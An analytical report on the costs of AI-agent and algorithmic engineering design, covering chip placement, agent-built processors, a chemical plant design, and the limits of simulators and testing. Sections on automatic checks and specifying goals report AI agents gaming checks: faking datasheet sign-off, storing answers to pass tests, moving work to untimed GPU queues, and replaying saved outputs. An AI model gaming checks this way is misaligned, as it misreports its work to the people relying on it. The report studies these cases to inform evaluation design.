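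All these figures come from the people who evolved the antenna, and they are not entirely consistent. One passage compares three person-months with "five months," which could mean more than five person-months if the contractor had several people on the job. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, also describe the evolved and conventional antennas as "comparable in performance," which is hard to reconcile with 93% against 38%. The safest reading is that evolution produced an antenna at least as good with somewhat less labor.

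NASA flew three copies of the evolved antenna in 2006. Each of the three satellites carried two antennas, so the other three antennas must have been something else, and most of the satellites did not carry the pairing that reached 93%. Linden and colleagues expected evolutionary design to spread as computers and simulators improved. But they were specialists in both antennas and evolutionary search, and a firm without such people would have had to hire or train them before saving anything.

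### AlphaChip

The dispute over Google's AlphaChip shows how much a claimed crossover depends on what the machine is compared with. AlphaChip decides where to put a chip's largest blocks, such as memories, a task called macro placement. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that their method took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human designers in power consumption, performance and area, work they said took engineers months. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the research, describes the human baseline as a production team that had refined its layout over several weeks with feedback from a commercial tool.

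AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It places the blocks one at a time on a grid, and then a faster method positions the much smaller standard cells. The program calculates the reward from the length of the wires, the density of the cells and the congestion of the wiring. This calculation is quick because it doesn't require laying out the full wiring, but a layout with a high reward can still turn out worse on the finished chip.

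Critics objected that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. One was simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes less likely to accept those that make it worse. Google's *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip did better than annealing, but a 2022 study at Google claimed that properly implemented annealing did better than AlphaChip. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) compared both methods with a commercial tool, an academic program called RePlAce and human experts.

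The table shows their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in an older manufacturing technology. The computing costs are based on their cloud prices of $33.06 an hour for AlphaChip's hardware and $3.21 an hour for a server. The server price is assumed to apply to the other programs too. The human cost is based on the $154 an hour calculated earlier for a computer hardware engineer.

| Method | Hours | Cost | Extra wire compared with the commercial tool |
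|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, starting from Google's trained model | 64 | $2,116 | 43% |
| Simulated annealing | 11.2 | $36 | 25% |
| RePlAce | 0.31 | $1 | 16% |
| Human expert | under 12 | under $1,850 | 12% |
| Commercial tool | 0.33 | $1 plus the licence | 0% |

On this design, AlphaChip cost more than the human expert, even before counting the cost of training Google's model, and produced a layout with more wire. The commercial tool needed only 20 minutes. Even without reinforcement learning, then, machine placement was already far cheaper than human placement, at least before licence fees, and AlphaChip's real competition was other software.

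Other results were less one-sided. Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing technology, annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven and scored better in six. AlphaChip did better in six on a measure of how late signals arrive, which affects a chip's speed. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six tests on the two larger designs. On the smallest design, AlphaChip came close to the experts in some respects.

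The human times also cover different amounts of work. The experts whom Cheng and colleagues consulted took less than 12 hours per design, while Google's production team, which was repeatedly revising a commercial product, took weeks. A program that takes six hours saves a great deal of labor compared with weeks of revision, but at most a day or so of work compared with a single placement by an expert.

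Google's researchers replied that the critics had not trained AlphaChip on other chips first, as the method requires, had given it too little computing power and might have stopped training too early. They also objected that the critics' study used older manufacturing technologies and had not been peer reviewed. These were reasonable objections to the first version of the study, because an untrained program has to learn each chip from nothing, and a method that depends on learning needs enough computing power for a fair test.

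Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work. They started from the trained model that Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended number of training rounds, added designs in a 7-nanometer technology and used about ten times as many data-collection processes as before. On Google's public test design, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's published reference results, which suggests they were using the program correctly. Annealing still did better on that design and used a fraction of the computing.

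The one remaining difference in computing was that Google had used twice as many data-collection processes. Cheng and colleagues estimated that their setup was about 2.6 times slower than the one Google recommended. On the faster setup, the BlackParrot run would take about 25 hours, and it would cost about $810 if the hourly price were the same. That could be less than the cost of the human expert, but it would still be more than 20 times the cost of annealing. The faster setup would probably cost more per hour, so $810 is probably an underestimate for AlphaChip.

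No agreed test has settled the dispute. According to Cheng and colleagues, as of November 2025 Google had still not released all the code and data behind the Nature paper, so outsiders could not reproduce its central comparison. Google says it has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its AI chips. That is good evidence that the layouts are fit to manufacture, but it does not show that they cost less than the alternatives.

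*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but criticizes it for needing too many trials. It also notes that the quality of a placement depends on factors such as power delivery and electrical characteristics, as well as wire length. To address these problems, it proposes learning the reward from the work of human experts, which gives human designers a new role in the method.

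## What designs by AI agents cost in 2025 and 2026

Compilers, synthesis programs and AlphaChip each automated one step of a design job. AI agents can carry a job through many steps, and in 2025 and 2026 several researchers published what that cost. Most of the reported costs are for tokens, and most are small. Few researchers recorded how long people spent specifying, supervising and checking the work, so these low costs are weaker evidence for a crossover than they seem.

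### A processor from 219 words

In March 2026, the startup Verkor reported that its agent system, Design Conductor, had taken a small processor from a written specification to a finished layout in 12 hours. The processor follows RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor must support. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) print the whole 219-word specification in their paper, *Design Conductor*. It lists the connections to memory, sets a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz and requires a check against Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

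The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by following instructions through the processor one clock cycle at a time. It then wrote each part of the circuit together with a test for that part, ran whole programs on the simulated processor, and compared every result with Spike's. One comparison failed because the processor executed an instruction that a jump should have skipped, and the agent traced the error to the circuit that should have discarded that instruction. Finally, to improve speed, the agent took two versions through to layout, one that loses one clock cycle at each branch and one that loses two, and found that the faster version was feasible.

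The best version ran at 1.48 GHz, about 8% short of the target. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance with that of an Intel laptop processor from 2011. Nobody has manufactured the design, and Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* points out that the layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometer process, not one that a factory uses.

The specification took more human work than its length suggests. For example, someone had to know to include a limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction. The agent measured its designs against that limit, and without it sometimes produced a much slower processor.

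### Estimating the token bill

Krishna and colleagues stopped the run after a certain number of tokens but didn't publish that number or what the run cost. They write that such a system has to keep making progress across "many tens of billions of tokens." Tom's Hardware took this as the amount the run used, but the sentence describes what the system must be able to do.

Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes a similar project with a complete record, in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models designed slightly simpler RISC-V processors on a single workstation with free design software. Four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes and used 24.9 million tokens, which would have cost $9.80 at public prices, or 39 cents per million. The price is low because more than 97% of the tokens were text that the agent had already read, for which Anthropic charges a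 tenth of the normal input price. Tokens cost at most 45 cents per million in the chemical plant project described below, which used a newer model, so prices around this level are probably typical of long agent runs.

Hsu's agent processed about 2,700 tokens a second, including the time it spent waiting for the design software. The table applies this pace and price to Design Conductor's 12 hours and values engineers' time at $154 an hour, the rate calculated earlier for a computer hardware engineer.

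| Tokens used in 12 hours | Agents needed at once | Cost | Engineer time at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 10 | $460 | 3 hours |
| 30 billion | 260 | $12,000 | 77 hours |
| 100 billion | 860 | $39,000 | 256 hours |

Design Conductor runs many agents in parallel, but hundreds seem like a lot for a processor this small. A bill of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars is therefore more plausible than tens of thousands, though a more expensive model would raise it. At SemiAnalysis's average of $5 per million tokens, the largest estimate would be $500,000.

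Whether this was a crossover depends on how long an engineer would have needed. A Tom's Hardware reader who designs chips commented that one or two people could take a design of this size up to layout. If they needed a month each, they would cost $23,000 to $46,000. The machine would be much cheaper at the low end of the token estimate and might be more expensive at the high end.

Hsu's $9.80 is probably much stronger evidence of a crossover for this kind of processor. The agent first built the simplest possible RISC-V processor and checked it against Spike, then used it as the reference for a faster five-stage version. Every design passed 40 standard tests, both before and after layout. But Hsu's processors lack the multiplier that Verkor's includes, Hsu did each run only once, and a company would require far more than 40 tests before spending millions on manufacturing. The processor is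 also a textbook design with many open-source versions, so the models' training data probably included similar circuits.

### What makes one design dearer than another

In Verkor's next paper, *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) address the objection about familiar designs. They gave an improved system a paper on TurboQuant, Google's method for compressing the working memory of language models, and asked for a circuit to implement it. They knew of no existing hardware for the method. In about 80 hours, the agent chose an architecture, wrote and tested the circuit, and fitted it to an FPGA, a chip whose connections users can set after manufacture. The tokens cost 12 times as much as those for the first processor.

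Krishna and colleagues give the token cost of three other designs in the same way, relative to the first processor.

| Design | Relative token cost | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|
| First processor | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New feature for an existing network switch | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Unit that adds and subtracts decimal-point numbers | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Encryption circuit | 4 | 4 |
| TurboQuant circuit | 12 | 6.7 |

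The tiny adding unit cost twice as much as a whole processor. The agent spent most of the unit's tokens on testing and generated 918,000 test cases. The network switch cost the least, and its instructions were by far the most detailed. A person had already decided how many adders to use, where they should go and which data to send first. This suggests that the cost of tokens depends on how much checking a design needs and how much thinking people have done beforehand, at least as much as on the size of the circuit. The pattern is tentative because there are only five designs, and four of them were made with newer models than the fifth.

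Krishna and colleagues describe the new system as able to handle tasks 80 times larger, but its largest bill grew only 12-fold. This complicates the forecast, reported by Tom's Hardware, that the computing needed will grow faster than the complexity of the design. Better models and software presumably account for part of the difference between the two figures, so we can't tell from them how cost would grow with task size if the technology stayed the same.

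The TurboQuant circuit was also tested less thoroughly than a product needs to be. The agent lacked simulation servers, so it could test the full system only on a text of 64 tokens, while real uses involve thousands. More servers would solve that problem but would add to a computing bill that so far is almost entirely for language-model tokens.

### An ammonia plant for $255

The most detailed accounts come from chemical engineering. In October 2026, Artur Schweidtmann of Delft University of Technology had agents design a plant near Rotterdam that would make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. The paper *ChemE-as-Code* breaks down the $255.31 cost of the 63 agent sessions. Six sessions fixed faults in the platform's software and one calculated performance figures. The other 56 were for the design itself and cost $223.51.

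| Part of the work | Sessions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept: requirements, material flows, equipment list | 3 | $12.02 |
| Completing and signing off the concept | 5 | $9.11 |
| Process simulation | 3 | $30.44 |
| Piping and instrument drawings | 6 | $34.63 |
| Control and equipment lists | 2 | $7.01 |
| Layout, materials and cost estimate | 26 | $89.50 |
| Hazard study | 4 | $11.83 |
| Datasheets, pressure relief and final checks | 7 | $28.96 |

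All the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5. One session did each piece of work and another reviewed it. Reviewers sent work back 13 times and found engineering defects. For example, a designer had used heat-transfer figures for gases near atmospheric pressure in a part of the plant that runs at 150 times that pressure. Reviewing and fixing accounted for about a quarter of the design cost, or nearly half including the final jobs that closed open points.

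Schweidtmann intervened eight times in the main stage, counting the written brief. He set budgets and rules for when to stop, had two software faults fixed, and made decisions the agents referred to him, including whether to allow two exceptions to the layout rules. The paper doesn't say how many hours this took, and its bill also omits the session that coordinated the other sessions.

The cost of developing the platform is a larger omission. The agents relied on about 143,000 lines of Python code and 109 instruction files that explain how to carry out engineering tasks. That cost has to be spread over many designs. Since the platform is open source, the next user pays nothing for it, but a firm that had to build its own would pay much more for its first plant design.

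The $255 token bill would buy two and a half hours of a mechanical engineer's work at the $102 an hour calculated earlier. Any engineering team would need far longer to produce simulations, drawings, a hazard study and a cost estimate for an ammonia plant, so the agents were almost certainly a cheaper way to get a first draft. The paper claims no advantage over a team, and its design is only preliminary. No independent engineer has reviewed the design, three of the eight pressure relief valves still lack a required capacity, and a hazard study needs a team of people to discuss and accept it. A week's review by one engineer would alone cost about $4,100, or 16 times the token bill.

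A cheap draft can still be useful if it shows that a project should stop. The agents estimated that the ammonia would cost €688 a tonne, compared with an assumed €439 for imports. A company that considered the estimate even roughly right could drop the plant without paying for a full design.

### What automatic checks miss

Schweidtmann also used the ammonia design to measure how much human checking the software could replace. The platform has 466 rules, such as one requiring every instrument on a drawing to appear in the instrument list. To test them, he planted faults in copies of the finished design, one at a time. The rules caught all 19 faults that he wrote knowing the rules, but only 4 of the 12 that a separate agent wrote without seeing them. Five more, including a relief valve set to open above the pressure its vessel could withstand, produced only a general notice that something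 had changed. The last three produced no warning.

An agent was then asked to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. It finished in 49 minutes for $8.55, and the checks found no errors. But the pipes, drawings and equipment sizes were still those of the smaller plant. The agent calculated that 36 pipes would carry fluid faster than their design allowed, which the checks missed because no rule compared flow with pipe size. The agent disclosed the problem in its report, but an engineer who looked only at the error count would have thought the job complete.

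Agents can also satisfy a check in ways its author did not intend. In one of the ammonia jobs, an agent marked datasheets as final so that a stage of the project would pass, and a reviewer agent caught it. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious case in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, from their trials with chip design software. They asked agents to write a program that improves circuits, and the resulting program passed hundreds of tests by looking up good solutions stored in advance. The circuits it returned were correct, but when the researchers tried circuits with no stored solution, they found that the program could not improve them.

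More checking isn't always worthwhile, because it uses tokens and attention. In one of those trials, a quarter of the human interventions the researchers examined were meant to stop agents from reviewing and documenting too much. Zhu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which encouraging a model to write tests raised its output by 19.8% without changing the number of tasks it solved. For the break-even calculation, this means that the remaining human work won't necessarily fall as token budgets rise, because someone has to decide which checks matter.

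### The engineer's share of the bill

Human work most clearly dominates the cost when engineers supervise each step. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) built two simple processors with an agent that proposed every part and every correction. An engineer had to approve each correction and could take over after a set number of failed attempts, such as three. Each processor took about a million tokens, which would cost between 39 cents and $5 at the prices above. One processor ran on an FPGA board, and the other got as far as logic synthesis.

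The agent wrote individual parts well but did not keep them consistent with one another. For example, different parts of a processor used different codes for the same instruction, and connections between parts had mismatched widths. The engineer had to fix several such faults, including missing logic for synchronizing signals. Mohammed estimates that the agent automated more than 80% of the repetitive coding and first checks, but does not report how long the engineer worked. A single day of the engineer's time would cost about $1,200, at least 240 times the token bill, so cheaper tokens would barely change the total cost of such a project.

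The agents in Mohammed's project used models from 2025. Verkor's later system needed no approval for individual fixes, but it still required human work. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck, and the only remedy they proposed was for designers to think through the limits on power, speed and area before the agent starts. According to Tom's Hardware, they estimate that five to ten experts would still have to guide the system to a production-ready chip.

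Verkor expects design teams to bring the most complex chips to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer, in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. A team of five to ten hardware engineers would cost between $350,000 and $1.4 million over that period, whereas a team of 100 would cost about $42 million over 18 months. These are forecasts from a company promoting its own product, and its largest published design is a single block of a chip. They give an idea of what a crossover in chip design would be worth, but they aren't evidence that one has occurred.

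An experiment at GKN Aerospace's Swedish engine business, which makes jet parts, used a different division of labor. Before engineers can calculate the stresses in a part, they have to convert load data from the engine's manufacturer into the form their own software needs. Ordinary scripts break when the manufacturer changes a file format or a unit. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) gave the task to an agent that reads the company's written procedure, inspects the data and writes the code to process them. The company's existing, verified tools still do the calculations, and an engineer reviews the plan and the results.

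The test data departed from the expected form in four ways, and the agent produced correct results in all 10 repeated runs. This is encouraging, but an agent with a true failure rate as high as 26% would still succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. An aerospace company could hardly drop its human check on such evidence. Two engineers with different styles of supervision also used the system. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that taking away routine work can leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role. An hour of uninterrupted checking may be harder to staff, and lead to more mistakes, than an hour of the mixed work it replaces.

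In this case, comparing the costs of single jobs would also miss a saving on maintenance. Companies pay to repair their automation whenever an interface changes. An agent that adapts to the new format avoids some of those repairs, even if it processes an ordinary file no more cheaply than a script.

### How much of the work a computer can test

Agents are most likely to work cheaply where a computer can test every candidate design, as Koza argued for evolutionary search. Zhu and colleagues tried to measure how common this is in research on chip design software (EDA). They had AI agents collect 8,420 papers published between 2022 and 2026 in four conferences and two journals, and selected the 2,380 whose main topic was core to the field. The agents then sorted these papers by what it takes to test their results.

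- 1,789 papers studied an established problem and tested their results by computation.
- 536 posed a new problem, such as an added constraint, that a computer could still test.
- 55 needed something from outside, such as a manufactured chip, a physical measurement or human participants.

The first two groups make up 97.7% of the core papers, which supports the idea that agents can do much of the research on chip design software without waiting for laboratories or factories. But the agents classified the papers from titles and abstracts alone, so they could have missed physical tests described only in the full text. University researchers also tend to choose problems they can study without a factory, so the share is probably lower in industrial work. And the figure covers research on design tools, while a company designing a chip must find out what customers want and whether the manufactured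 product works.

The trials show how far a project can get when a computer can test candidates. One professor and seven students, some of whom had never published a paper, chose eight problems and left most of the algorithms to agents. Within 4.8 hours, agents had found a new method for connecting points on a chip. It keeps both the total wire length and the distance to each point within twice the theoretical minimum. Another trial used a mathematical argument to cut the operations that a circuit optimizer has to consider from 40 to 31, with identical results on 66 circuits.

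Improving a complete tool was harder. The agents missed their target of a 5% improvement in a program that places a chip's components, even though a computer could test every attempt. In another trial, a circuit that scored better on the agents' simplified model could turn out worse after layout. Three projects spent 84% to 87% of their total duration on implementation, comparison and revision after their first concrete milestone. A cost forecast based only on the work up to the first good result will therefore be too low. The professor's estimate of only a few hours a week spent on supervision is from memory and excludes the students' time.

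### Agents for sale

The three large EDA companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, began selling or testing what they call autonomous engineers in 2026. These agents write circuit descriptions, plan tests, run simulations and correct the errors they find. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that the companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that all the agents still depend on older tools. That dependence is useful because the established simulators test whether a circuit works, independently of what the language model predicts.

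| Company | Product | Claim | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | ChipStack AI Super Agent | More than 40 times faster validation; a five-week loop in under a day | Early-access customers, second half of 2026 |
| Cadence | Maestro models for its agents | Up to 5 times the token efficiency of a general model and up to 30% better results | Select customers, late 2026 |
| Synopsys | Autonomous verification agent | Up to 50 times faster route to a validated circuit description | Second half of 2026 |
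| Synopsys | Debugging agent, used by AMD | Up to 40% shorter cycle time | For evaluation, July 2026 |
| Siemens | Fuse EDA AI Agent | Agents that verify their own work | Announced July 2026 |

The ChipStack claims come from a press release reprinted in Design & Reuse's *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*, and CIMdata (2026) gives the release's plan for early access. *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* (Downing, 2026) reports the claims for Maestro. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) covers Synopsys's and Siemens's announcements at a July conference. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys has since combined seven specialized agents in a platform called Autopilot, which it plans to release generally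 by the end of the year.

These are all the vendors' own figures, and "up to" describes the best result, not the usual one. The smallest claim, a 40% reduction at AMD, is the closest to a customer's daily work. Synopsys (2026) calls it an initial result, and it amounts to working 1.7 times as fast, far less than 40 or 50 times. Cadence's example for its larger figure is NVIDIA, which uses the agents but also supplies the technology they run on.

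A faster cycle is also not necessarily cheaper. If agents shorten a five-week loop by running hundreds of simulations at once, the client gets the result sooner, but the simulations cost as much as before and may require more software licences. Verification often accounts for more than half of spending on a chip, according to Krishna and colleagues. If it accounts for exactly half, a 40-fold saving in its cost as well as its time would reduce total spending by 49%, because the other half would stay the same. The fivefold token efficiency claimed for Maestro matters even less where people are the main expense. It would have saved about $200 on the ammonia plant, or the cost of two hours of an engineer's time.

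### The cases in the break-even formula

Machine design is cheaper when computing, the remaining human work (*r* hours), extra licences (*L*) and failures (*F*) together cost less than the *h* hours engineers would need. For agents, the computing cost is mainly tokens. Only the Buildrix benchmark of building-engineering tasks, described earlier, includes a measured *h*, and the cost of finding and repairing its failed runs is unknown.

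Even when the other terms are unknown, dividing the token bill by an engineer's hourly cost gives the number of working hours that the agents must save to pay for themselves, assuming licences and failures cost nothing. For the ammonia plant, this is two and a half hours, so the agents would be cheaper even if the people who specify, supervise and review the design spent almost as long as a conventional team. In the table, a dash marks a term missing from the comparison.

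| Case | Engineers' hours, *h* | Computing bill | Hours to save | Residual work, *r* | Extra licences, *L* | Failures, *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor's first processor | — | $460 to $39,000 (estimate) | 3 to 256 | — | $0 | — |
| TurboQuant circuit | — | 12 times the first processor's | 36 to 3,100 | — | — | — |
| RISC-V processors on one workstation | — | $9.80 | 0.06 | — | $0 | — |
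| Simple processor with an engineer approving fixes | — | $0.39 to $5 (estimate) | up to 0.03 | — | — | — |
| Ammonia plant | — | $255 | 2.5 | 8 interventions, hours — | $0 | — |
| Jet engine load data | — | — | — | — | $0 | 0 of 10 runs |
| Trials with chip design software | — | — | — | a few hours a week for the professor, students — | — | some goals missed, cost — |
| Commercial chip design agents | — | — | — | — | — | — |
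| Building-engineering tasks | 8 to 160 | $0.58 | 0.006 | — | — | 21% of runs, cost — |

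## Costs that cheaper computing does not remove

Token bills for AI agents are already small, so further savings depend mostly on the rest of the job. Someone has to specify what the design must do, find the simulator's errors, test the product and take responsibility for it. Much of this work falls under the residual-work term *v* in the break-even rule.

### Specifying the goal

A search program works only from the goal and limits that someone has written down, so these must include requirements an engineer would take for granted, such as that a camera lens has to fit in a camera. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases where the written goal and limits were incomplete. In one, evolutionary search produced a lens system that met every formal requirement and scored twice as well as designs from a conventional optimizer, but one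 of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick.

Adding a limit on thickness takes a minute, but working out which limits are missing is expensive. In another project, physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues explain that experts often don't rule out solutions that seem too ridiculous to need excluding.

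The same problem arises in ordinary engineering offices. When Pradas-Gómez and colleagues developed their agent for jet engine load data, they found that GKN Aerospace's written procedures omitted steps that experienced engineers knew from practice. An agent could not follow the procedures reliably without those steps. Part of the cost of adding them is an investment, because a complete procedure also helps new employees and can be used for many later jobs.

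AI agents also exploit incomplete goals, and researchers have counted how often this happens in work on GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a GPU. An AI rewrites a kernel to make it faster, and a test program checks the output and measures the running time. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the test timed only one of the GPU's queues of work. Of 250 generated programs, 82 moved work to queues that the test didn't time, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automated checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate with less precision than the task required. Other submissions replaced the timing function, or saved the answers from the correctness check and replayed them during the timed run. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) found that speedups would have looked up to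 1.9 times as large without such checks.

These figures also support a more optimistic view, because software caught the cheating and a rule written once protects every later run. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), after agents returned saved outputs, the developers added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. People still set the tests and step in when progress stalls, but they don't review or edit the code. For a company that needs thousands of similar kernels, specification might cost very little per design.

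Writing tests without loopholes will cost more in a new field or for a one-off product, where nobody has found the loopholes yet. *CUDA-L1* describes them as impossible to anticipate before training. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports similar behavior from AlphaEvolve, which exploited tests that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. AlphaEvolve's users got better at instructing it with practice, so this cost falls with experience, though not with the price of chips.

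### When the simulator is wrong

A perfectly stated goal doesn't help if the simulator measures it incorrectly. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design control software for braking aircraft landing on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues recount that the search found nearly perfect solutions almost immediately. These solutions applied a force so large that the number didn't fit in the computer's memory and became zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing.

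Simulators also make ordinary errors, and a search tends to select designs that benefit from them. Suppose each design's score is its true quality plus a random error. The design with the best score probably had a favorable error, and that error is likely to be larger when there are more candidates. If all the candidates are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, the best score out of 10 will be about 8% too high on average, and the best out of 100,000 will be about 22% too high. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and cheaper computing makes it worse by allowing a search to test more candidates.

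A larger search can still be worthwhile. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate is real. A larger search is riskier when the simulator is accurate for ordinary designs but badly wrong for a few strange ones, as Feldt's was, because it is more likely to reach the strange ones and rank them first.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this causes trouble in wing design. A learned model scores a wing in about a second, while computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a detailed simulation of the airflow, takes about 30 core-hours. Optimizers and AI agents explored designs with the learned model and could test a limited number of them with CFD. Of 6,629 CFD requests, 4,009 returned no score. In 2,730 of those, the software could not divide the space around the wing into a usable grid, and most of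 the rest failed during the airflow calculation.

When Yang and colleagues tried 1,000 wings that had succeeded before, the software produced a usable grid for 999 of them. This suggests that the searches were failing because they had moved to unusual shapes. The learned model was trained only on successful simulations, so it often gave high scores to wings that CFD could not simulate. A wing whose simulation fails might still fly well, but the designer has no evidence that it would.

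Errors can also be much larger for the winning design than for typical ones. *ShapeBench* (2026) used a learned model of wing cross-sections whose average error in drag was 0.37% in smooth flow and 2.0% after a stall. For the design with the best ratio of lift to drag, the learned model's result differed from that of a more detailed simulator by about 9%, and for some other designs the difference was up to 18%. Part of the increase comes from using a ratio, which amplifies errors, but the model was also least reliable at the edge of its range.

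Designers can reduce such errors by running the better simulator on the designs that the search ranks highest and retraining the faster model on the results. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) did this for modules that switch high electrical power. In the first round, the faster model underestimated stress by about a quarter in the designs it rated best for stress. Two rounds of checking removed most of the error for the designs with the best overall trade-offs. In an example from *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026), 32 well-chosen tests were enough to move a search from a false best design to the true one.

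Cheaper computing helps with this part of the problem. At 1 to 5 cents per core-hour, a CFD run on a wing costs 30 cents to $1.50, so a design team can already afford to check hundreds. But the better simulator also has errors. The detailed model of the power modules differed from measured warping by 15% to 34%, compared with 2.9% to 5.7% for a commercial model, and finding either figure required measuring real modules. *Fidelity Regret* (2026), which deals with circuits built from genes, notes that a program can verify that a design is correctly written and connected while an unmeasured error in the simulator still ranks it above a better one.

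### Propellant slosh

Measurements are sometimes very hard to get. An aerospace engineer responding to Daniel Kokotajlo's thought experiment about vastly more computing power gave the example of propellant slosh in zero gravity, where the limit is a shortage of good experimental data. Liquid moving in a half-empty tank pushes the spacecraft around, and on the James Webb Space Telescope the liquid can take more than 20 minutes to settle.

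*Nanosatellite Design Considerations for a Mission to Explore the Propellant Sloshing Problem* (Fogel, Mishra and Burlion, 2024) describes how few experiments there have been on slosh in weightlessness. Aircraft can create weightlessness for only about 20 seconds at a time, which is too short for these experiments. A Dutch satellite launched in 2005 to study slosh returned no data on the water in its tank, so researchers had to infer what they could from the satellite's motion. Experiments on the International Space Station followed in 2015 and 2017.

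Kokotajlo replied that imperfect simulators are already useful. Engineering work on slosh partly supports him. Engineers routinely replace the liquid in their calculations with a pendulum or a weight on a spring, and the 2017 experiments confirmed several of the assumptions behind these models, including the assumed slosh frequency. A search could probably rely on such models for a familiar tank and an ordinary maneuver.

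SpaceX's second Falcon 1 flight, in March 2007, shows where useful simulators can fail. The rocket's two stages touched as they separated, the second stage turned sharply to correct its course, and the propellant began to slosh. The rocket lost control about five minutes after launch. SpaceX had left out baffles, which damp the motion of the liquid, because slosh had looked like a low risk in simulations. According to Fogel and colleagues, those simulations didn't include the disturbance that started the slosh. With more computing, SpaceX could have simulated thousands of disturbances, but somebody would still have had to think of including contact between the stages.

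### Testing and certification

Chip designers do most of their testing before anything is manufactured, because a mistake in silicon is expensive. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on custom chips and FPGAs, this testing, called verification, took roughly half of project time. Much of it is simulation, which gets cheaper as computing does, but people also write the tests, work out why they fail and decide when to stop.

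Most custom chips don't work well enough to go into production the first time they are manufactured. The share of projects that succeeded on the first try fell from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. It was 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026, according to *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* by Harry Foster, Siemens's chief scientist for verification.

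Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits from alarm about these figures. The true decline may be smaller, because Siemens changed how it recruited participants after 2022, and many of the 2026 participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Foster warns against blaming a single cause and points out that faults now come from firmware, safety, security and power as well as logic. A design agent that writes flawless logic would therefore prevent only some of the failures.

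Aircraft need much more physical testing. Airbus launched the A350 in December 2006, first flew it in June 2013 and received European certification in September 2014. The flight-test period took about 15 of the 94 months, or a sixth. Testing and certification as a whole took a larger share, because engineers test materials, parts and systems on the ground for years before the first flight and prepare analyses for the regulator throughout. Designing the aircraft overnight by computer would not have shortened the flight tests or the ground tests.

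Testing that both designs need does not change the date of the crossover, because it adds the same amount to the cost of each, but it does reduce the percentage saved. In the worked example, free computing would cut the cost of a design from $75,000 to $15,000, or by 80%. If each design also needed $100,000 of testing, the total would fall from $175,000 to $115,000, or by 34%.

If only the machine's design needs extra tests, those tests delay the crossover as any other residual work does. Regulators may well demand them. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect the use of AI agents in certification to be contested, because agents give different answers on different runs and nobody can formally verify their reasoning. They argue that regulators should judge an agent by its results on tests of the task. That standard is reasonable for a calculation with a known answer but harder to apply to a new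 part with no reference result.

### Review and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on the saving. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. The same arithmetic applies to design. If checking accounts for a share *q* of the original cost and everything else becomes *k* times cheaper, the new cost as a share of the old is

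*q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*

As *k* grows, the second term disappears and the cost approaches *q*. The total can therefore fall by a factor of at most 1/*q*.

| Checking's share of the original cost | Other work 10 times cheaper | Other work 100 times cheaper | Other work free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times cheaper | 9.2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper |
| 30% | 2.7 times cheaper | 3.3 times cheaper | 3.3 times cheaper |
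| 50% | 1.8 times cheaper | 2.0 times cheaper | 2 times cheaper |

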